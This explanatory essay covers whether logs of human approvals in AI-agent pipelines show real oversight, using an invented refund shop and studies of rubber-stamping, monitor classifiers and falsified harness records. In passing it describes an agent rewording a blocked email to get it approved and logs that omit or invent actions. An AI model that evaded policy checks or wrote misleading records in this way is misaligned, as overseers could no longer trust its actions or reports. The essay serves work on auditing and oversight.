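# Audit trails of small human decisions in automated systems, and when they are invalid

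## What a human audit trail is and why it is proposed

A human audit trail is a stored record of the decisions people make inside an automated system, which an organisation keeps so that someone can check the system later. Such records exist because much software now does most of a job by itself and stops at set points for a person to approve, edit or reject something. The system logs each decision. If a customer complains or a regulator asks who was overseeing the system, the organisation can produce the log. Writing on these trails is spread across computer science, the study of human error, auditing and law, and has no single founding text.

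The system is an automated pipeline, which is a chain of steps that leads from an input to an action in the world. Software carries out most of these steps. In many newer pipelines, some are carried out by an agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or email. A decision point is a place in the pipeline where a person has to approve, edit, reject or choose. The reviewer makes that decision while the system is running and can see the live case. The auditor later reads the trail to judge what the system did, usually with only the information someone chose to store.

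### An invented refund system

Online shops are an easy place to picture all this, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* already lists a refund agent among its examples. The shop that follows is invented, and so are its numbers. It handles 10,000 refund claims a month. A language model reads each claim, proposes an amount and drafts the payment, and a clerk clicks at three points:

1. Once the model has read the claim, the clerk confirms the category (say, "arrived broken") and the order that the model matched to it.
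2. Once the model has proposed an amount, the clerk approves, changes or rejects it.
3. Once the model has drafted the payment, the clerk releases it to the bank.

That makes 30,000 clicks a month, and every click leaves an entry. Here is the whole entry for the second click on one claim.

| Field | Value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | rf-0048213 | A unique number for the entry |
| timestamp | 2026-11-17T10:42:08Z | The time of the click, by the server's clock |
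| system | refunds-eu | The pipeline in which the click happened |
| event_type | amount_decision | The decision point, here the second |
| claim_id | C-77120 | The customer's claim |
| actor | clerk-14 | The login of the reviewer |
| decision_source | person | A click, as opposed to a preset rule |
| model_id | refund-reader-3.2 | The version of the model that made the proposal |
| policy | REF-04, version 7 | The refund rules in force that day |
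| proposal | €84.00, arrived broken | What the model put forward |
| decision | approved | What the clerk answered |
| reason | (empty) | Optional free text |
| prev_hash | 9c1e… | A fingerprint of the entry before this one |
| curr_hash | 41b7… | A fingerprint of this entry together with the last |

The skeleton follows the common set of fields that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes for every event in a trail. The two fingerprints make the log tamper-evident, because anyone who recomputes them can detect a later change. The policy field has a counterpart in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), which gives a sample record of an analyst approving an agent's work. That record contains more than the shop's, adding a link to the related tool call and three signatures, including the approver's.

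Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents a log event that records whether its software let the model use a tool. The event contains the decision, "accept" or "reject", and a decision_source field that shows where the decision came from. Some source values stand for a configured rule. Others stand for a user and distinguish temporary permission from permanent permission. Without this field, an "accept" from a person would look the same as an "accept" from a settings file, and an auditor counting acceptances would mistake automatic approvals for human oversight.

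A decision point does not produce a trail by itself, so someone has to build the record separately. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of what agents do, finds that common frameworks for building agents can stop and ask a person without keeping evidence of the answer. For example, LangGraph has a pause function that, according to the paper, leaves no verifiable history.

### The case for the trail

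The simplest argument for a human audit trail is that it attaches a name to each decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue this most forcefully in *Who Can Say No?*. They write mainly about the laboratories that build the most capable AI, but put the same questions to any organisation that uses such systems. They want a named person attached to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Before anyone acts on a decision, they want a record of who supplied the evidence, who objected and in what words, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. The outcome is added later. They fear that without this record, committees will obscure who made a decision, and a catastrophe could be mistaken for an accident even though someone approved the decision that led to it.

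They also recognize that a record can fail to provide accountability. It gives what they call answerability, which means that somebody has to explain the decision. Accountability requires the explanation to lead to a correction, a remedy or sometimes a penalty, and if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They add that the named person must be senior enough for the name to mean something. Clerk-14 is hardly senior enough, since the clerk did not choose the model, write the refund rules or decide how many claims one person should get through in a morning. A trail that holds only the clerk's login attributes all 30,000 decisions to the person with the least power over how they were made.

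The trail should also let people reconstruct events. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and emails somebody outside the company, who reports the next day that the message disclosed things it should not have. An auditor can see the query and the email. But a policy check may have blocked an earlier version of the email, after which the agent reworded it and got a person's approval. The approval is genuine whether or not this happened, so if the log leaves out the blocked attempt, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

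Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to confuse. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. A system has auditability if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. An auditor asks five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence itself is trustworthy. One missing field can make the third question unanswerable. If the shop's entries lacked the version of the refund rules, nobody could later establish whether €84 was within the limits at the time, even with many more entries of the same kind.

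*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) argues for recording human approvals, overrides and corrections along with the agent's own actions, so that an organisation can reconstruct decisions and assign responsibility across humans and machines. These are now close to the standard reasons for keeping a human audit trail.

Recording small decisions also takes much less staff time than checking every case in full. If a proper check of one refund claim, with the photographs and order history open, takes six minutes, then 10,000 claims a month take 1,000 hours, which leaves the shop little reason to use the model. Three clicks per claim, at ten seconds each, take about 83 hours in total, and an auditor who reopens 100 claims for ten minutes each adds another 17. Writing the records takes almost no time. Nian and colleagues cite a gate that inspects each of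 an agent's tool calls before it runs, can refer a call to a person, and signs a record of the outcome. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The approach therefore saves human attention, but the saving is real only if ten seconds of a clerk's attention achieves nearly as much as six minutes would.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of industry guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends logging approvals with timestamps and reviewer identities as "an auditable record of human oversight". The page opens by warning that routing every action through a person leads to rubber-stamping. A company that followed only the logging advice would have a complete record of approvals given without real review.

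### Reviewability, an idea from administrative law

Of the fuller proposals, reviewability has the longest legal pedigree. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) took it from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision generally examines whether the process was right, not the outcome. It checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether there was even an appearance of bias, and whether the person responsible for the decision handed it over entirely to somebody else, though taking advice is allowed. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so judges have long experience of reviewing decisions without a full account of the thinking behind them.

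This approach suits machine learning because a reviewer can apply it without understanding the model's inner workings. The reviewer can examine which factors the designers selected, what data they used to train the model, what inputs it received in the case at hand, and which outputs a human relied on. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records at every stage of a system's life, from commissioning through model building and decision-making to investigation. They borrow the practice of reviewing the whole process, but do not want companies to meet the legal standards of public bodies.

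They say the information in a record should be relevant to the people who will demand an account, accurate (which they take to include complete and representative), proportionate to the level of detail those people need, and comprehensible to those people. What meets these criteria depends on the audience, so a customer with a broken lamp, the shop's finance department and a data protection regulator would each want different information from the refund trail.

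Two of their points apply directly to trails of small decisions. First, the record must capture how people actually use a system, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedures. A manual that requires clerks to open the photographs before approving is no evidence that clerk-14 opened one. Second, recording everything does not solve this problem. It needs vast storage, creates a store of personal data that others may want to exploit, and can overwhelm the person who has to read it, making the process harder to understand.

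Audit trails inherit their focus on process from law, and a sound process can still produce a wrong refund. Judges can accept this because judicial review was never meant to replace the official's judgment. But a trail that would satisfy a court on process may not show whether the refund system pays the right amounts, which is a question about the merits. Cobbe and colleagues write that even useful transparency may not give a definitive understanding of how a process works, and that its value is limited without real means of control.

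### The audit trail as a ledger

Ojewale and colleagues turn the general idea into something that an engineer could install. They define an audit trail for a language model as a "chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions", and give it five characteristics:

- Comprehensive coverage: the trail spans every relevant stage, from the assembly of training data to monitoring after release, and includes the handoffs between organisations.
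- Chronological integrity: entries carry times and a sequence.
- Immutability: once an entry is in, nobody can alter it without leaving evidence.
- Accessibility for audit: the entries have a structure that people with the right permissions can search.
- Decisions as first-class objects: approvals and similar acts sit in the same trail as the technical events, with their reasons and scope, and not in somebody's email.

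The proposal goes beyond good engineering practice because it records human decisions. Software teams already log training runs and releases, but they tend to lose track of who agreed to them and on what conditions. The scheme has three types of event for these decisions. An Approval authorises something, such as putting a model version into service. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the normal controls, within limits of time or scope. An Attestation states that a condition is met, such as that the licences for a dataset are in order. Each event records the decision's owner, rationale, scope, any constraints, and supporting documents. Rules in a high-stakes sector could then require an Approval before every release, and a program could check that they were followed.

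In one example from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later call unsuitable. Investigators could use the trail to look up which version of the chatbot was live, with which settings, and who had authorised it, but they would still have to interview staff and analyse other logs to find out why this customer got this advice. Ojewale and colleagues note that a trail verifies that events occurred in a certain order, but not that one caused another. In the refund shop, the log can show that clerk-14 approved €84 at 10:42 and that €84 left the account a minute later, but investigators would have to infer that the approval caused the payment.

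As Nian and colleagues point out, the proposal also follows the lifecycle of a model (training, release, monitoring) rather than an agent's run, with its tool calls, retries and approvals. Applied to the shop as it stands, the scheme would record who allowed refund-reader-3.2 to go live, but would not by itself record who allowed the payment on claim C-77120. The format can easily be extended to small decisions, as in the invented entry, but a release committee that meets once a month and a clerk who clicks every few seconds are doing different kinds of things, even if both leave an event of type Approval. Ojewale and colleagues built a working software library to show that the recording is feasible. They leave to future research whether auditors reach better conclusions with such a trail.

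These aims have since gained broader support. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion document on agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Organisations that deploy the agent should protect those logs and use them when something goes wrong. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Legislators are moving in the same direction, and the EU's AI Act, for example, requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. The companion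 document, however, treats the question of whether anyone can understand the record under legibility, and human approval under a separate principle on oversight, so a system could fully meet the auditability principle with no human decision in its log.

### Schulman's stricter version

The proposals above deal with how to record a human decision, while *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk by a co-founder of OpenAI, deals with what should count as one. Schulman suggested a "leash" that very capable AI systems would enforce on themselves. The AI would need a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a transaction of sufficiently high value or the firing of an employee. The person would have to understand the action's rationale, benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". The AI might have to teach the person the relevant background first, and perhaps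 set a quiz to check that they had understood it. Schulman thought the idea was worth starting on at once, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password also protects its user against fraud.

Alongside "approved", the record would include a set of questions and the reviewer's answers, which an auditor could examine. This evidence would still be limited, because the system requesting approval would also choose what to teach the reviewer and what to ask.

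Schulman called the idea preliminary and "deeply flawed in its own ways". He objected that the rule slows things down, so there will be a lot of pressure to get rid of it. In the refund shop, two minutes of explanation and quiz at each of 30,000 clicks would take 1,000 hours a month, the same time as checking every claim in full. The rule is therefore practical only if few actions count as consequential. Somebody then has to decide which ones do, and the rest go back to a quick click or no click at all. He considered the most serious flaw to be political, because once regulators are involved, every occupation has a reason to lobby for a compulsory human. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Much of the benefit of AI could disappear that way, and audit trails would fill up with approvals from people who were there only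 because the law required it.

### One word in the log

Most audit trails contain a login, a time and the word "approved", but no quiz to check the approver's understanding. According to Brömme, such a record can support the claim that a specific approval or rejection was recorded and linked to a policy, provided someone can separately verify who the approver was, what that person had the authority to approve, and which version of the policy applied. The record does not by itself establish that the decision was wise or legally sufficient, or that the approver understood the consequences.

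A record of a human decision may not establish that the decision had any effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took public workflows written for n8n, a tool that chains software steps together, and replayed each one with an approval and with a rejection. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 held the action back after a rejection and four went ahead. Three of the four never checked the answer, and so sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". The researchers had picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is a poor guide to how common the fault is. If a reviewer had approved the action in any of the first three workflows, an untampered log would have shown a request,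 an approval and then the action, in the right order, even though the approval made no difference.

An audit trail is valid for a stated question about the system's behaviour if an auditor can use it to answer that question correctly. A log that shows who was on duty may be useless for checking whether the shop paid the right amounts. An audit is invalid when the trail cannot support its conclusion, even if the conclusion happens to be true. The shop may well have paid all its November refunds correctly, but its auditor has to rely on 30,000 entries, nearly all with an empty reason field. It is unclear what an entry that reads "approved" proves about the refund.

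## What a trail must contain to show what the system did

The refund shop's entry for claim C-77120 is valid evidence that somebody logged in as clerk-14 clicked "approve" on the €84 refund, as long as the logging software works. It is not valid evidence that anyone checked whether the lamp arrived broken, because a clerk who studied the photographs would leave the same entry as one who never opened them.

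Organisations seldom say which question they want an audit trail to answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can test a typical assurance, such as "a person approves every external email", until somebody has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop might state that every refund refunds-eu paid in November 2026 followed a signed-in clerk's approval of that refund claim and that amount. This assurance is much narrower than "people oversee our refunds", and it leaves open whether the clerks looked at anything, but an auditor could reach one of Zhao's three verdicts on it: supported, contradicted or undecidable. To find it supported, the auditor has to account for every payment, while a single payment without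 an approval contradicts it if the approval log is complete.

### Janssen's test for whether a record can answer a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) states the general requirement more formally. Let D be the finding to be established and E the record. E is sufficient to establish whether D is true if some procedure can derive the correct answer from E in every case within D's scope. No such procedure exists if two different histories would leave the same E, but D is true in one and false in the other.

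Janssen limits this to yes-or-no findings about particular events, which excludes fairness and robustness because they concern patterns over many cases. For such findings, he argues that E must contain a typing and the relation on which the answer depends. The typing assigns the recorded events to legally relevant categories, for example by marking a file as personal data. The relation could be who had authority over an action, or which piece of information came from which source.

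He applies this to four findings, comparing each with a bare log that records only that an action happened, when it happened, and whether the system permitted it. One finding is whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. In the refund shop, suppose a supervisor can recall a payment until the bank collects the day's file. On Monday the supervisor is on shift and the bank collects the file twenty minutes after the clerk releases the payment. On Tuesday the bank collects it within the same second. A bare log shows a permitted payment on both days. To tell the days apart, the auditor would need to know who had the authority to recall the payment at that moment and how long it could be recalled.

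Another of Janssen's findings concerns whether an information barrier held. One agent in a firm may read a "deal room" of confidential documents about a planned takeover, while a second agent sends messages to the firm's trading desk. The rules permit both actions. The firm has a problem only if something in the messages came from the deal room, and a list of permitted actions cannot show that. The record would have to link what the second agent sent to what the first agent read, and mark the deal room and the trading desk as opposite sides of the barrier. Even then it would miss some leaks, such as when a person reads something on one screen and types it into another.

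The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, because Janssen describes a log that lacks certain facts and then points out that nobody can recover those facts from it. He accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already held the missing information, so its practical importance depends on what real logs contain. The criterion also requires both typing and relation, but in his plan for testing it he mentions findings that depend on typing alone.

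Janssen plans to give three panels of practitioners the same cases. One panel would get a bare log, another a log with links showing what came from what, and the third a record with both links and legal categories. Participants could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log did about as well as the panel with both links and legal categories on findings that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of the July 2026 version, Janssen had not recruited anyone, and no results seem to have appeared since.

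Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for answering the question. According to Janssen, the criterion makes a record legible but does not ensure that it is truthful. A record can have all the right categories and links and still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest.

### Five conditions for a trail of human decisions

A trail that is supposed to show human control has to meet further conditions, and no single author sets them all out. The five below combine Zhao's requirements for records with work on what makes a human overseer effective, chiefly by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

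- Coverage: every consequential step passed through a recorded human decision.
- Judgment: the reviewer had the information that the decision required and really used it.
- Binding: an auditor can check that the action carried out was exactly the one the reviewer decided on.
- Causal effect: a different human decision would have changed the outcome.
- An honest recorder: whatever writes the log writes what happened, and neither omits nor invents anything that matters.

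Nian and colleagues' five questions for the auditor are about the record, so a system could do well on all of them even if the clerk never looks at the screen.

We can see why each condition matters by imagining a good month at the refund shop, with careful clerks and accurate entries, then changing one thing at a time while the log stays the same. If a change makes a true claim false, the only safe verdict an auditor can reach from the log alone is Zhao's "undecidable".

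A trail must first cover everything the system did. A developer adds a fast lane for claims under €15, and the software pays 2,000 of these on top of the usual 10,000. No clerk clicks on them, so they leave no entries. The auditor reads the same 30,000 entries as before and correctly finds that a person approved every refund in the log, but one in six refunds is not in the log and had no reviewer. The shop's software does not write the bank statement, which lists all 12,000 payments and would reveal the gap. Zhao recommends comparing a trail with an outside record in this way, checking each for entries missing from the other. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gateway's record does not establish who sent the fourth, since a person might have used the account.

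A lapse of judgment is harder to detect from outside. Clerk-14 might still spend ten seconds on each claim but spend them looking at a phone, or might be conscientious but see a blank photograph panel because of a fault. The entry would be the same either way. Sterz and colleagues would say that the clerk with the blank panel lacks epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation. They also require self-control, which a job can undermine by being so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its policy indicates. It asks for evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject, what the screen displayed, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The shop could work out its rejection rate, but it never recorded when a claim appeared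 on the screen or what appeared with it. Researchers can measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not from entries that record only "approved".

Binding fails if the clerk approves €84 for the customer's card and a fault in the payment software swaps the account number before the file reaches the bank. The shop's entry has no field for the payee, so it looks the same whether or not the swap happened. Zhao found a similar omission in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. In Zhao's email example, by contrast, the approval has to name the recipient and include a fingerprint of the attachment, so nobody can pass it off as approval of a different email.

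Circumstances can also change between the approval and the action. Deng and colleagues had a banking agent request a transfer that the reviewer approved only on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve. When the agent resumed, the software made the transfer anyway, in all four approved runs with each of three models. The amount and payee still matched the approval, but the condition no longer held.

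### What causal effect means

A decision had a causal effect if another answer that the reviewer could have given would have led to a different result in the world, with everything before the decision held fixed. Suppose the refund shop's payment software sends the file to the bank whatever the clerk answers. Only a rejection would expose this fault, so nobody can find it from the log of a month in which clerks rejected nothing. Past rejections that held back a payment are some evidence that the button works, though perhaps only for that kind of claim and that version of the software.

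The direct test is to replay the same case with opposite answers, as Deng and colleagues did on public workflows. This also catches approved work that never happens. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but sometimes lost track of the approved work when a workflow resumed after a pause. Of 672 approved actions, 336 never happened. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked, so the reviewer's choice made no difference in those 336 cases. After the researchers repaired the code that resumed the work, all 672 approved actions went through. The 672 runs were variations on 42 proposed actions, at points chosen to test pausing and resuming, so the failure rate of one half is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

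Sterz and colleagues call this requirement causal power and warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. A working button can also be a pseudo-option. If the shop sends every rejected refund to the next clerk until somebody approves it, a rejection only delays the payment. An auditor therefore has to decide which outcome matters. The effect of a rejection on the next screen is easy to establish, but establishing its effect on the payment may require following the claim for several days.

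### Who writes the record

The trail must correctly record whether a person or the software made each decision, and this is the easiest condition to take for granted. Suppose Clerk-14 goes to lunch, and after a minute without an answer the software approves the refund itself but writes "person" in the decision_source field. Checking the entry's cryptographic fingerprint won't reveal the error, because nobody changed the entry after it was written.

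In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on the records of coding agents. The software that runs an agent's tools, called a harness, usually writes the record of the run too. The researchers added a chain of fingerprints to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, but a separate log kept outside the harness exposed every false record.

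Software can also write a misleading record without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of its record. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps for this or a similar reason, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model did most of that examination, and a second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

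These experiments did not test the logging of human approvals, because the researchers had answered the coding tools' confirmation prompts in advance. But in many systems the program that runs the agent also records the approval, so approval records have the same weakness. In the proofs, Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any. The fabricated sentences suggest that a cautious auditor should allow for invented actions too.

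Few questions need all five conditions. For the refund shop, they match up roughly as follows.

| Question | Conditions it depends on |
|---|---|
| Did clerk-14's login approve €84 on claim C-77120? | Honest recorder |
| Did a person approve every refund the bank paid? | Coverage, binding, honest recorder |
| Did a person check the evidence for every refund? | Coverage, judgment, honest recorder |
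| Would a rejection have stopped this payment? | Causal effect |
| Did human review control what the shop paid? | All five |

Even all five do not guarantee that the payments were right, since a careful clerk can still be wrong about the lamp.

### How much more a fuller record can answer

An organisation can close some of these gaps by recording more, though there is little evidence on how much this helps an auditor. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) reports one small comparison. It proposes a software layer that takes a goal, considers several ways of reaching it, removes those that break a policy and picks one of the rest. The layer saves a "decision artifact" with the options, the reasons for rejecting some of them and the reason for the final choice.

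Chernov compared this record with an ordinary log from Gatekeeper, a tool that checks proposed changes to a computer cluster. Gatekeeper receives one proposal, admits or rejects it, and logs the verdict with an explanation. The test was which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone, without rerunning the software or looking up the policies.

| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Ordinary log |
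|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that complied with the policy? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is based on ten decisions. Chernov, the sole author, also built the prototype and chose the questions. The log was certain to do worse on several of them, because Gatekeeper never receives the alternatives and so can't record them. The questions may also have been fairly easy for the artifact, since the prototype scored six out of six even though it recorded only three of the seven kinds of content the design calls for in full, three in part and one not at all.

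Chernov considers the last question the strongest test because it involves no judgement by the author. In all ten cases, the selection could be derived again from the artifact, which shows that the record is internally consistent. An artifact with an invented list of options could also pass, so the test cannot replace an honest recorder.

No person took part in any of the ten decisions, so the comparison cannot show whether a fuller record would reveal poor human review. It does point to a gap in the refund log. The entry records that the model proposed €84 and the clerk approved it, but not whether the model also considered other options, such as a replacement lamp or a full refund of €120. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the clerk had several options to choose from or only the €84 to approve.

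### Traces made for debugging

Many agent systems already keep detailed traces, which developers mostly want for finding out why a run failed, but these may not be adequate audit trails. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a trace may show that an agent sent a message without showing whose request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or who could retract it. The paper distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority and policy behind it, the person responsible, and a procedure for questioning the action and doing something about it.

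One study examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance texts. Traces or monitoring were clearly visible in 37 documents, the limits of the agent's authority in 17, and a pause or check before a consequential action in only 6. Just one document clearly described a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed.

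These counts are limited evidence, because one person did the coding and the researchers chose documents that were rich in technical detail. A paper about a new coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. So the study shows what outsiders can learn from public descriptions, not how many deployed systems lack a record of authority. Still, it suggests that the missing relations are a practical problem and not just a feature of an imagined log, which bears on the doubt about Janssen's criterion. Nian and colleagues similarly report that in the existing tools they surveyed, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents rarely appear as identifiable stages in a trace.

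*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists the fields that one implementation uses to fill the gap: who requested the action, who owns the policy, who runs the software, who has final authority, and the chain of approvers, if any. The implementation also records which account the agent used and where the action sent data, because knowing who made the request is not enough to tell whether an employee's agent copied a file to a private account. The shop's entry includes the clerk's login and the version of the refund rules, but not who owns those rules or who gave clerk-14 the power to approve €84.

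Like Cobbe and colleagues, Shi and DiFranzo warn against simply keeping everything. They propose one record for each action, with different views for different readers. A developer might see every tool call, while the customer would see what happened to the refund, on what authority, and whom to ask for a correction. Each view would carry the same action identifier, so the explanation given to the customer and the log shown to the auditor refer to the same event.

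## Whether a recorded approval reflects a real judgment

The refund shop's log can't show how many mistakes clerk-14 would notice. Measuring that requires showing reviewers a known mistake and counting how many object. Anthropic did this with 1,053 people and published the results in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). A research vendor paid professional testers to work with it in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the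 real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and 910 approved it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary work, Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts, and most of those prompts are probably harmless. These are different groups of people, but testers late in a session seem to have refused a clearly dangerous command not much more often than users refuse permission prompts in general.

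Anthropic also ran the same commands through a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block the agent's next action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and was equally effective early and late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110.

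There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the study to explain why it was switching users to the classifier. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose if something broke. A developer with a real customer database at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might also read more carefully than usual. The study measured one kind of reviewer, one product and one kind of mistake, so a refund clerk might do much better or worse.

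The article also covers real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, with an AI model grading the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work.

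Outsiders have not repeated the tester study. The same article also reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded. Willison (2026), a blogger who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, asked for more independent confirmation of that result, and it would be reasonable to ask the same for the tester study.

### What users approve in ordinary work

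Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported 93% in March. These figures don't show whether users are reviewing the commands, because they don't measure how many bad commands users catch. The approval rate would be 97% if users rejected exactly the 3% of commands that were bad, or if they rejected 3% at random. The refund shop's rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because the shop does not know how many of the proposed refunds were wrong.

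Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts a whole piece of work, but they reject almost nothing at another decision point in the same product. However, a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they would rather do the job differently. The 39% rejection rate is some evidence that people read plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

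Many users have also set the agent to stop asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a short Python script. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off entirely.

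A standing rule is a human decision, but somebody may have made it months earlier with a different task in mind. If the log has no field like decision_source, one click on "don't ask again" can look like many separate human reviews.

### How much one approval tells an auditor

Suppose an auditor believes that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and then learns that a person approved a particular command. The approval should lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that this command is dangerous, and the auditor can use the tester study to calculate roughly how much.

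Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. Reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, or about 86. The study does not show how often they approve safe ones, but 97% is a plausible assumption, since users approve that share of all prompts and most prompts are probably safe. At that rate, they approve 9,603 safe commands. Of the 9,689 approved commands, 86 are dangerous, so approval reduces the risk that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%.

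The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approve | dangerous) ÷ P(approve | safe)

The odds before the approval are 1 to 99. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean that an approval carries no information, and a ratio near 0 would make it strong evidence of safety.

| Who approved the command | Approves if dangerous | Approves if safe | Likelihood ratio | A 1% risk becomes |
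|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who never looks | 97% | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.98% |
| Average tester | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.89% |
| Tester early in a session | 83% | 97% | 0.86 | 0.86% |
| Classifier | 11% | 99.6% | 0.11 | 0.11% |

The classifier's 99.6% comes from a separate test in March, in which an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands, so the last row is approximate.

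The assumed 97% hardly affects the result for the average tester. Even if reviewers approved every safe command, the ratio would be 0.864 and the risk would fall only to about 0.87%. An approval is weak evidence of safety because reviewers catch so few dangerous commands. For one approval to reduce a 1% risk to 0.1%, they would have to catch about 90% of them.

An auditor would learn more from the few rejections than from an equal number of approvals. On the same assumptions, reviewers reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, so a rejection raises the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 4.4%, although most rejected commands would still be safe. An organisation that offers its approvals as evidence is offering the less informative records.

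The shop's 30,000 entries do not make the approval on claim C-77120 any more informative. To learn more from that approval, the shop would need to know how often its own clerks catch errors, which it could estimate by planting known errors among the claims.

### Why people click through

The most familiar explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Agent developers tend to speak of approval fatigue, which also covers tiredness and the wish to get on with the job. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires and calls for a study that measures the decline in real people. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is a crude measurement of that kind.

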